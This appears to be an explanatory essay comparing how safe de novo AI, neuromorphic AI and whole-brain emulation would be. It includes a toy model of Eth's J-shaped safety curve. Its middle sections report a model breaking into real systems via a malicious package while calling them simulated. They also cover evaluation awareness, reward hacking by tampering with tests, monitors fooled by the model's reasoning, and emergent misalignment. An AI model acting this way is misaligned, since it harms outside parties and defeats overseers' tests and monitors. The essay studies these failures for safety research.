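# The relative safety of de novo AI, neuromorphic AI and whole-brain emulation

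## The three routes to artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people across most or all intellectual work. Engineers could try to reach it by three routes, which differ in how much they copy from the human brain. De novo AI copies nothing from the brain. Neuromorphic AI copies important principles or parts of the brain's workings, but does not reproduce any particular person. Whole-brain emulation (or emulation) reproduces one particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the software thinks and behaves as that person would. Every route raises the problem of alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue aims that are acceptable to people, but the problem is quite different on each.

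Daniel Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compared the three routes, building on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Most alignment research at the time assumed a de novo system, and Eth thought the other two deserved comparison as well. He acknowledged that other routes exist, but expected that what is true of these three would often apply to them too.

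### What each route takes from the brain

On the de novo route, programmers devise algorithms that yield intelligence. In a 2014 essay for The Conversation, Bostrom described the purest form of this, a mathematical approach that works from first principles and makes little or no use of biology. He favoured it because it would probably force the programmers to understand what they were doing, much as a student who works out the exam answers has to understand more than one who copies a classmate's. But not every de novo method requires such understanding. Genetic algorithms, which breed programs by mutation and selection, can also produce a design that is not based on the brain, and Bostrom disliked them because they can succeed while their makers understand little. Today's large language models are de novo as well. Engineers choose an architecture and a training method, and the model acquires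 its abilities by training on enormous amounts of text.

A de novo system has no human nature to build on, so its developers have to work out how to align it with any chosen values at all, and then how to specify human values in a form it can use. The second task requires defining concepts such as fairness or happiness explicitly, which Eth called a Herculean task on its face. Developers might avoid it by having the system learn human values from watching people or from their feedback on its behavior.

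Neuromorphic AI starts from neuroscience. Bostrom pointed out that researchers already know a few of the brain's principles: it is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement (adjusting what it does in response to reward), and it handles perception in a hierarchy. A few more principles might be enough to build an AI "with elements cribbed from biology", without getting the biological details right. The makers need to understand conceptually how the brain works, at least in the parts they borrow. Eth noted that where they don't know how the brain performs a task, they can write a different algorithm that does the same job.

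Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of such systems, calls them "brain-like AGI". In *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), the opening post of his series, he expects engineers to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can. Some highly intelligent people have never had a sense of smell, and some people born without a cerebellum hold down jobs and live independently, so a brain-like AGI could probably do without either. His definition is also wider than Eth's, because it includes systems whose engineers reinvented the brain's methods by accident as well as those whose engineers reverse-engineered them. A company that has never employed a neuroscientist could therefore build a brain-like system, and for safety, the system's resemblance to the brain surely matters more than how that resemblance came about.

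In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that a neuromorphic AI may well have "radically nonhuman motivations", even though it is built like a brain. On his account, the brain learns under the direction of a reward function, which scores outcomes and so shapes what the system comes to want. The human reward function is a product of evolution, and he locates it around the hypothalamus and brainstem, two old regions deep in the brain. All human desires, including compassion and the desire for justice, come from it directly or indirectly. Programmers who copied the brain's learning machinery would still have to supply a reward function, and they could choose any they liked.

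Emulation requires a different kind of knowledge. Bostrom's proposed procedure is to freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices, image the slices under microscopes, use software to trace the connections between neurons, add mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early technical roadmap for the field, argued that this requires little understanding of the system as a whole. The makers need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that govern how its state changes from moment to moment. They do not need to know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that some understanding is still necessary, if only to recognise which data matter. The emulation would have the values of the person whose brain was copied,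 so how reassuring this is depends on that person.

Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a formal test for whether something is an emulation. Describe the original system by a state x that changes over time under some input I, and by the output O that it produces:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, *simulates* the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the original if F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that it reaches those outputs by the same internal steps. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences between a brain and its model would grow until the two diverged, and no model could pass the strict version of this test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker test that requires only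 that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

The distinction matters for safety because nobody can test a mind in every situation it will meet. If a system merely matches a kind person's behaviour in the situations its makers tested, we don't know how it will behave in others, but if its behaviour has the same causes as that person's, there is at least some reason to expect it to stay kind.

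### Cases that fall between the routes

Sandberg and Bostrom list the "species generic" emulation, a simulated human brain that is no particular person's, as a distinct level of success. It shows the full range of typical human behaviour and capacity to learn. An individual emulation must also have activity that resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and it keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Eth put the generic brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation, and that seems right. It might have human drives if its developers reproduced the brain regions that supply them, but they could not use a known person's life history to judge its character. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a strategy memo, interprets one leading projection of progress in the field as ending in a generic brain of this kind rather than a copy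 that preserves a personality.

According to the same memo, most work on emulation so far holds the connections between neurons fixed and leaves out plasticity, the changes in neurons and their connections that underlie learning and memory. A "frozen" copy of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories. It could still qualify as an emulation under the minimum requirements that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) proposed in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In the summary on the project's website, a "minimal brain emulation" covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of their connections (a connectome), distinguishes types of cell, represents each neuron at least as a simple spiking unit, and runs at the timescale on which neurons fire. The list does not include plasticity. Zanichelli and colleagues state that meeting the minimum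 does not guarantee faithfulness, and a frozen copy clearly falls short of software that behaves as the person would.

Sandberg and Bostrom used "partial brain emulations" to mean emulations of subsystems or small volumes of the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay opposing such research, uses the term more broadly for anything that embodies some of what makes human brains powerful, down to a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. It also includes the methods and knowledge for making such things. Most partial emulations would not be minds and would pose no danger on their own, but an engineer who builds one into a working AI has made a neuromorphic AI, whatever the original research was for.

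A failed emulation can therefore turn gradually into neuromorphic AI. In the essay's example, a team cannot measure how a person's neurons learn, so it uses machine learning to train substitute rules until the model performs well. The model might match the person over thirty seconds but become increasingly alien as the inhuman learning rules take effect, though its makers would very likely still call it an emulation.

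Unlike the generic brain, a "digital twin" of a brain models a specific person, but it leaves out most of the mind. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* (2026) describes it as a model that researchers build from one person's measurements and keep updating with new ones. Current twins reproduce selected features of a brain's structure and activity, and the plan for better ones is to combine electron microscopy of small regions with statistical maps of cell types and whole-brain MRI scans. A model fitted to someone's recordings simulates certain signals but has no general intelligence, so it doesn't belong on any of the three routes, though the data behind it could help with two of them.

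The remaining case is the language model, which learns from human writing and can sound much like a person. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't. The diary holds far too little information to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. In the discussion beneath *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes is slightly more generous and calls language models "a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know". The two views are compatible, because a language model takes much of its content from people but almost none of its mechanism from brains. Its mechanism makes it de novo by design, while its human content makes present de novo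 AI less alien to human values than Eth had reason to expect in 2017.

### Neuromorphic chips are a separate matter

In its older and more common use, "neuromorphic" describes computer hardware that works somewhat like neurons. In their writing on the safety of such hardware, Can Rager and Kyle Webster describe two of its main features. Some chips compute with spikes, brief signals whose timing carries part of the information, so fewer signals have to travel and the chip uses less energy. Others store data where they process it, whereas conventional computers lose time moving data between a separate memory and processor. Stranger designs include networks of tiny wires that assemble themselves at random when someone places a drop of them on a surface.

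Neuromorphic hardware does not determine what kind of AI runs on it. A language model on a spiking chip is still de novo AI, and the demonstrations that Rager and Webster cite are ordinary narrow tasks such as image classification and lane detection for cars. Brain-like software also does not need brain-like chips, and an emulation run on ordinary graphics processors is still an emulation. Byrnes points out that neuroscientists simulate neurons on conventional silicon all the time, and that a silicon machine drawing a thousand times the brain's power would still cost less to run than a worker paid the minimum wage where Byrnes lives.

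The separation might not be perfect. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta treats it as an open question how closely hardware must resemble the brain for an AI to match the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. She suggests that if cognition depends heavily on the properties of living cells, neuromorphic computing will have to merge with synthetic biology. That would make brain-like AI harder to build well, but it would not obviously change the AI's goals.

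Some companies work on both brain-inspired algorithms and hardware, which adds to the confusion about what counts as neuromorphic AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish plans to study cortical columns (a repeating structure of neurons in the cortex) with electron microscopes, in the hope of building AI models that need far less power than language models. It is reportedly also in talks with a chipmaker about a processor to run its model. Flourish is on the neuromorphic route because it plans to look for algorithms in the brain that are worth copying, not because of the processor.

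### Three meanings of "safer"

Asking which route is safer can mean any of three questions. The first is how likely the finished system would be to do great harm if it worked as its makers intended. The second is which system the world should want first, given that the others will probably follow and that whoever or whatever is in charge by then will have to manage their arrival. The third is what by-products the research would make available to other people along the way, whether or not it succeeds. Eth called it naive simply to pursue whichever AGI would be safest if completed first, because work towards one technology can deliver another. Bostrom calls this technology coupling.

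One could believe that a finished whole-brain emulation would be the safest AGI anyone could make, and that the world would be better off if it came first, and still oppose the research needed to build it. Suppose a laboratory sets out to emulate a wise and kindly scientist. After ten years it works out how the cortex learns, but it needs another twenty to copy the scientist. From the tenth year onwards, any AI company could take the learning algorithm and attach its own reward function. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes roughly this position, arguing that solving everything about emulation would be great but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of it would be quite bad. Timing also matters. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts human emulation a few decades away, and preferring that emulation come first is of little use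 if it cannot arrive in time.

Bostrom and Eth both rank neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the three, because they think it would inherit the brain's disorder without its compassion. Eth ranks faithful emulation as the safest and de novo AI second, and would like emulation to be developed first. Bostrom leaned towards developing de novo AI first.

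## Is AI designed from scratch easier to understand and align?

Bostrom and Eth ranked neuromorphic AI below de novo AI partly because they expected a system designed from scratch to be cleaner. Eth drew this as a line on a graph, with AI tending to be messier and harder to align to "arbitrary values" (whatever values its makers choose) the more it resembles the brain. In 2017, most alignment researchers pictured de novo AI as either an extension of existing machine learning or an abstract agent such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run.

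The abstract agents explain much of the hope. An agent of this general kind chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

summed over the possible outcomes w. P(w | a) is how likely the agent thinks an outcome is if it takes that action, and U(w) is how much it values that outcome. Its beliefs are in P and its goals are in U, so a designer could in principle inspect the goals, swap in different ones and prove theorems about what the agent would do. A proof would even cover situations that nobody had tested, as long as its assumptions held there. Eth did not conclude that de novo AI would be safe, because somebody would still have to write U, and even a large safety effort might fail.

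### How engineers make a language model

Nobody can identify a U in today's most capable de novo systems. Engineers design some things by hand, such as the architecture (how the network's layers connect), the mix of training data and the scoring rules. But the model's abilities lie in its parameters, many billions of numbers that an automatic procedure sets.

The parameters start out random. The network takes in a stretch of human text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training software checks which token actually came next and nudges all the parameters in the direction that would have made it slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this amounts to minimising

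L(θ) = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1); θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and x_t for the token at position t. Predicting a physics textbook is easier for a network that represents some physics, and predicting a quarrel is easier for one that represents what each person wants. Nobody writes those representations. The procedure keeps whatever arrangement of parameters predicts well.

The resulting model can continue any kind of text, including a racist pamphlet, so developers train it further. They usually begin with examples of a helpful assistant answering questions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and each attempt receives a score. The score may come from a human rater, another model applying written principles, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely, which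 raises the expected reward E[r(x, y)] for a response y to a task x. But the grader can only reward what it can detect, so a model that tampers with the tests may earn the same score as one that fixes the program. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Neither formula has a separate term for the model's goals. Any goals it has are spread through the same parameters as its knowledge of French, and an engineer can inspect every parameter without learning why the model gave a particular answer. Bostrom listed neural networks and reinforcement learning among the brain's principles. Both are now standard in de novo AI, so it has some of the messiness that he and Eth expected from brain-like designs.

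### Reading and altering a model's internal states

Interpretability research tries to recover some of the lost transparency after training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered short prompts. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features representing Texas were active as the model produced the answer "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones representing California, the model answered "Sacramento", as they had predicted. This is good evidence that they had found a real step in the computation.

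In the same work, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. They also found that Haiku added 36 and 59 using parallel pathways, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. But when they asked Haiku how it had done the sum, it gave the explanation a person would give, carrying the one, which wasn't the method it had used.

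Other researchers have found ways to measure and change a model's character traits. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's average internal activity when it displayed a trait, such as flattery or malice, with its activity when it did not. Adding the difference to the model's activity made the trait appear. Measuring activity along the same direction during further training helped them detect unwanted changes in character. They worked with small open models, and finding a direction that corresponds to malice is much less informative than reading a list of the model's goals. Still, nobody can do anything comparable to a human brain. Some of this advantage comes from the model being software, however, and whole-brain emulations would share that part.

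### What the 2026 cybersecurity incidents revealed

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how a current model's aims hold up under pressure. It examines four accidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, where the model has to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The evaluators told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

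Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It decided to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and spent most of the session trying to get an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Early on, it had reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that it was probably on a simulated internet.

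In July Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it changed its mind after running experiments on the transcripts. Investigators showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

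The investigators also restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. When they added stronger signs that the setting was real just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it mistakenly believed the target was simulated, changing that belief should have changed its behaviour, and mostly it didn't. But when a line of output stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model therefore took real harm into account, but only when it had very strong evidence that the harm would be real.

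Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns this activity into a paragraph of English. In 44 of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the tool found an internal signal that the environment was real. Another tool found representations of words like "probably" in 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it never wrote down. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and it still places more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions. If the model had the clean design assumed in the older argument, investigators could have looked up what it believed.

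Current models work through hard tasks in ordinary English, which provides a kind of transparency that the older argument did not anticipate. This written reasoning can still mislead. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read the reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's talk of a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, caught such behaviour reliably.

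The assessment also found that the models stayed on their assigned task, never tried to hide what they did and did not coordinate with other agents. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but Anthropic never found a single root cause for the bias.

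The problem also arose outside misconfigured tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests for which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

### What stands in for a proof

Without theorems, developers argue for safety by accumulating evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment through a chain of claims, including that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support this one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training that the current models received, and direct assessment of those models.

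Such a case is weaker if its lines of evidence can fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four lines had a 30% chance of missing a badly misaligned model. The chance that all four missed it would be less than 1% (0.3⁴) if their failures were independent, but 30% if they always failed together. The lines that rely on testing could fail together if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, a possibility Anthropic includes among the limitations of its analysis.

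Some measurements support that worry. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal readings linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can tell how far to discount the audits. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is also hard to know whether training made it safer or taught it to game the benchmark.

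METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's case in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it tested the argument more than the models. Anthropic had already raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents (SiliconANGLE,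 *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, is more positive about the models themselves. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. He wrote this before the 2026 incidents, but the two assessments don't really conflict, because a model can behave well in nearly all of its ordinary work without giving anyone grounds for confidence about what it would do with much more power.

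### Whether human text gives a model human values

A system trained on human writing might acquire human values, a good model of human values, or only human-like behaviour. A person can easily have one of these without the others. A con artist, for example, may understand exactly what a victim cares about and use that knowledge to rob them.

Current AI systems have a good working model of human values. Mythos 5 recognised unprompted that attacking real software users would be wrong. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a business test after describing the practice as unethical. In both cases, this knowledge did not control what the model did.

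Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* how loosely the two can be connected. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they asked the model selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

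The control suggests that the flawed code itself did not cause the damage. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on human text learns to represent many kinds of character, and that further training selects among them as well as teaching skills. An assistant secretly sabotaging its users is evidence of a malicious character, so training on such examples would favour one. If so, a network can learn both decency and malice from text, and developers have to bring out a decent character and keep it in place.

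Some of the human-like behaviour in the 2026 incidents resembled the way people justify bad decisions. Mythos 5 became less willing to admit possible harm as it went further into its plan. It acknowledged harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The internal research model indicated in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against real targets, then carried on in 210 of those cases, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

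It is less clear whether the models picked this up from human writing. Anthropic found biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it did not increase as that training went on. This is consistent with the bias coming from human text but does not establish that it did. A strong drive to finish tasks could produce the same excuses in a system trained on no text about people. Behaviour that looks human can also have non-human causes, as Haiku's account of its arithmetic showed.

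On balance, training on text seems to give a model a good understanding of human values, and later training usually makes it act on that understanding reliably enough for everyday use. It would be generous to call this having human values. Hubinger, though, thought the choice between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude. This is only an opinion about one favourite model, but the comparison with a person is fair because people also fail to act on what they believe. It doesn't settle whether a copy of a person would deserve more trust.

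### Eth's two problems today

Language models have changed the problem of specifying human values far more than the other problem Eth saw in aligning de novo AI. Developers no longer have to define fairness mathematically before a system can work with the idea. Anthropic describes the character it wants for Claude in plain English, in a document it calls a constitution, where it asks Claude, among other things, to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Getting a machine to interpret "happiness" as people mean it is no longer the main obstacle, but specifying values is still hard where people disagree or where a situation is too strange for ordinary concepts to settle.

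Eth's other problem, aligning a system to any values at all, has changed less. Developers can shift a model's behaviour with a few thousand examples, but Betley and colleagues did so by accident. The harder task is to make an aim hold under pressure, and the best illustration involves a simple instruction rather than a deep human value. In one experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

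The old claim that de novo AI is the easiest kind to align to arbitrary values has lost most of its support for existing systems. It may still be true of the kind of first-principles design Bostrom favoured, but the leading companies aren't building that.

### How capable de novo AI has become

Such a design would also start far behind current AI. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, notes that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

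Performance on long, open-ended work is more uneven. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and saw it choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. So de novo AI beats nearly everyone at some intellectual work, but it has not clearly reached AGI.

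METR thought the risk of misalignment low mainly because AI capability was limited, but capability is growing so fast that this reason may not hold for long. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

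## Why a partial copy of the brain may be the least safe design

Bostrom and Eth had two separate complaints about neuromorphic AI. One was about the people building it. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, worried that they could succeed "with a less than full understanding of what is being built". The other was about what they would leave out: the result would have some of the brain's intelligence but no human motives by default. Eth found this logic "straightforward and sensible". It comes down to four premises:

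1. Engineers who borrow the brain's mechanisms end up with machinery that is messy and that they only partly understand.
2. The messier a system is, and the less its makers understand it, the harder it is to align with any values they choose.
3. The borrowed mechanisms do not bring compassion or the other safeguards found in people.
4. A full copy of a person's brain does bring them, at least if that person had them.

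If all four are true, a partial copy is less safe than either a full copy or a system designed from scratch. But a de novo system also has no compassion by default, so only the messiness of neuromorphic AI, not its missing safeguards, can explain why it would be worse than de novo AI. Eth accepts that an emulation might be even messier, but its makers would not have to instil values in it, because it would already have some.

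In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom claimed only that neuromorphic designs are less safe than de novo ones in expectation, and granted that some de novo designs are less safe than some neuromorphic ones. He also suggested in a note that an emulation might be defined as something that reproduces a human's values, or the full range of a human's ways of thinking and valuing. On that definition the fourth premise is close to a tautology, because a copy that lost the person's values would not count as an emulation. The premise gives no assurance that a real project would succeed in making an emulation. Bostrom expected cruder technology to produce a "distorted human-ish mind" first, and thought the work would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI even before that.

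### Eth's J-shaped curve

Eth drew the argument as a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Let s be the similarity, from 0 (nothing copied) to 1 (a perfect copy), and let S be the safety. The graph adds two effects to a starting level S₀, the safety of a clean de novo design:

S(s) = S₀ − k·s + V(s)

The term k·s is the safety lost to messiness, which Eth drew as a straight line sloping down. V(s) is the safety gained from having human values, which he drew as a curve sloping up, on the grounds that an AGI "especially similar" to the brain contains them. The slope of the total is V′(s) − k, so safety falls while a little more similarity adds less through values than it removes through messiness, and rises after that. If the gain from values comes mainly at high similarity and eventually exceeds the total loss from messiness, safety falls and then rises above its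 starting point, tracing the J.

Eth put no numbers on the graph. Here is an invented formula with the right shape, purely as an illustration:

S = 0.5 − 0.4s + 0.8s⁸

Safety is lowest at an s of about 0.67, where the slope, −0.4 + 6.4s⁷, is zero. It returns to the de novo level of 0.5 at an s of about 0.91, where 0.8s⁸ equals 0.4s.

| Similarity (s) | Safety with the messiness term | Safety without it |
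|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

(The scores have no units, so a value above 1 means nothing special.)

On these numbers, a system four-fifths of the way to a human brain is much less safe than a de novo system. Without the messiness term, the dip in safety disappears: every step towards the brain makes the system at least slightly safer, so a partial copy is safer than a de novo system. If the messiness penalty is cut to a quarter of its size, the dip is shallow, with a lowest score of about 0.45.

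The exponent reflects a different assumption, that human values arrive almost entirely at the end. If s⁸ is replaced with s², the lowest point moves to 0.25 and the curve rises back above the de novo level at 0.5. When human values arrive determines where the dip is, but there is a dip only if brain-like systems really are messier.

### Whether brain-like systems are messier

Brains are hard to understand. The essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* quotes an account of research on the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a few dozen neurons that drive the rhythms of its stomach. After decades of work on its wiring, electrical activity and cell biology, neuroscientists still cannot fully explain how even some small parts of it work. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and it can change its composition over time.

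An engineer who copied circuits like that in detail would copy their complexity too, but one who borrowed only a principle, such as a rule for how connections change with experience, might end up with something short enough to write on a whiteboard. Eth himself expected neuromorphic AI to need more conceptual understanding than emulation does, which doesn't fit well with the idea that its makers would be copying blindly. What the system learned by following the rule would still be hard to understand, just as the makers of a language model know exactly how they trained it but can explain little of the result.

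Bostrom's complaint about genetic algorithms, where computing power partly substitutes for insight, surely applies to the training of today's models too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it is hard to prove mathematically that neural networks are safe, and that most attempts to guarantee safety either avoid neural networks or differ significantly from how the best models are usually trained. The clean de novo system at the left end of Eth's graph is therefore mostly a research goal.

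A trained de novo system belongs lower on the invented scale. If the penalty for its obscurity is 0.25, for example, it scores 0.25, just below the lowest point on the curve. Nobody knows the real size of either penalty, so we can't assume the old ranking of 2014 designs holds for the ones companies are building now.

Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, goes further and treats unpredictability as part of general intelligence. A useful agent needs autonomy, creativity, its own motivation and the ability to keep learning, and Minai argues that these qualities also allow it to deceive, disobey and do harm. Its values could shift as it learns. Even if every AGI has these risks, whether or not it resembles a brain, that doesn't seem enough to show that Eth's downward line should be flat. Minai gives good reasons to think that no AGI will be perfectly aligned, but some imperfect systems could still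 be much easier to align than others.

Messiness might even have some advantages. Eth thought that the brain's tangled architecture would limit how quickly anyone could improve an emulation's intelligence, leaving people more time to react to a dangerous one. The same might be true of a neuromorphic AI, though probably to a lesser extent, because its makers (or the AI itself) could replace any borrowed part that made it hard to improve.

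A better case for ranking neuromorphic AI as less safe than today's de novo systems depends on how developers build the neuromorphic system. Language models learn about human values from text and do much of their reasoning in readable English. A brain-like system that learned mainly from its own experience, under a reward function chosen by its programmers, might do neither. Researchers would also not have spent years examining it, as they have with language models. These differences would not make neuromorphic AI less safe if its developers trained it on human writing and got it to reason in readable English, and the definition of neuromorphic AI allows both.

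### Similarity is not a single quantity

Eth's graph has one axis for similarity, but a system can resemble a brain in several ways. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, uses three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the task the brain is trying to solve, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation in cells and synapses.

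A system can resemble the brain in structure without working like it, or the reverse. A "frozen" emulation might closely reproduce a brain's wiring and still be unable to learn. Language models have nothing like a neuron's biology, yet *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) describes attention, the central operation in most of them, as emulating the brain's "covert attention" (attending to something without looking at it). The same article traces convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, to the discovery of repeated feature detectors in the visual cortex. So it isn't obvious that present de novo AI belongs at zero on Eth's axis, or where else it would go.

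For safety, it also matters which part of the brain the engineers copy. The toy formula can show this if two variables replace s. Let m be how much of the brain's messy machinery a system contains, and v how much it contains of whatever gives people their values:

S = 0.5 − 0.4m + 0.8v

Eth's curve is one path through this space, with m = s and v = s⁸. A team that copied half of the learning machinery and none of the source of human values would be almost on this path and would score 0.30. A second team that copied half of what produces human values, with only a fifth of the mess, would score 0.82, nearly as high as the perfect copy. Yet the second team's system might be no more brain-like overall than the first's.

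The dip is a risk for teams that copy the intelligence first, the obvious order commercially. *Superintelligence* doesn't show that every partial copy must start with intelligence. But the second team's achievement is only assumed, as a number in a formula. To do the same, a real team would need to know which mechanisms produce human values and how to make them work outside a human brain.

### The case for copying selected parts

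Mineault and colleagues think such selective copying is worth pursuing. They note that humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, can cope with new kinds of situations, explore the world safely, work out what a speaker means and cooperate. They argue that because these abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, engineers may be able to transfer some of them to AI. This directly challenges the third premise, because it implies that borrowed parts could bring safeguards if engineers chose them for that purpose.

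The roadmap lists eight approaches, and Bostrom's objection applies to some much more than others. One approach is to use neuroscience methods to examine the inside of ordinary AI systems, which doesn't copy the brain at all. Another is to model the brain's sensory systems, find out what makes them hard to fool, and give AI the same robustness. Such a vision system has no aims of its own, so its lack of compassion hardly matters. More ambitious proposals aim to give AI better goals by inferring the brain's reward functions from data or by exposing AI to a curriculum modelled on evolution. The roadmap also considers detailed brain simulations, including biophysical models based on connectomes and recordings of neural activity, which are steps towards emulation.

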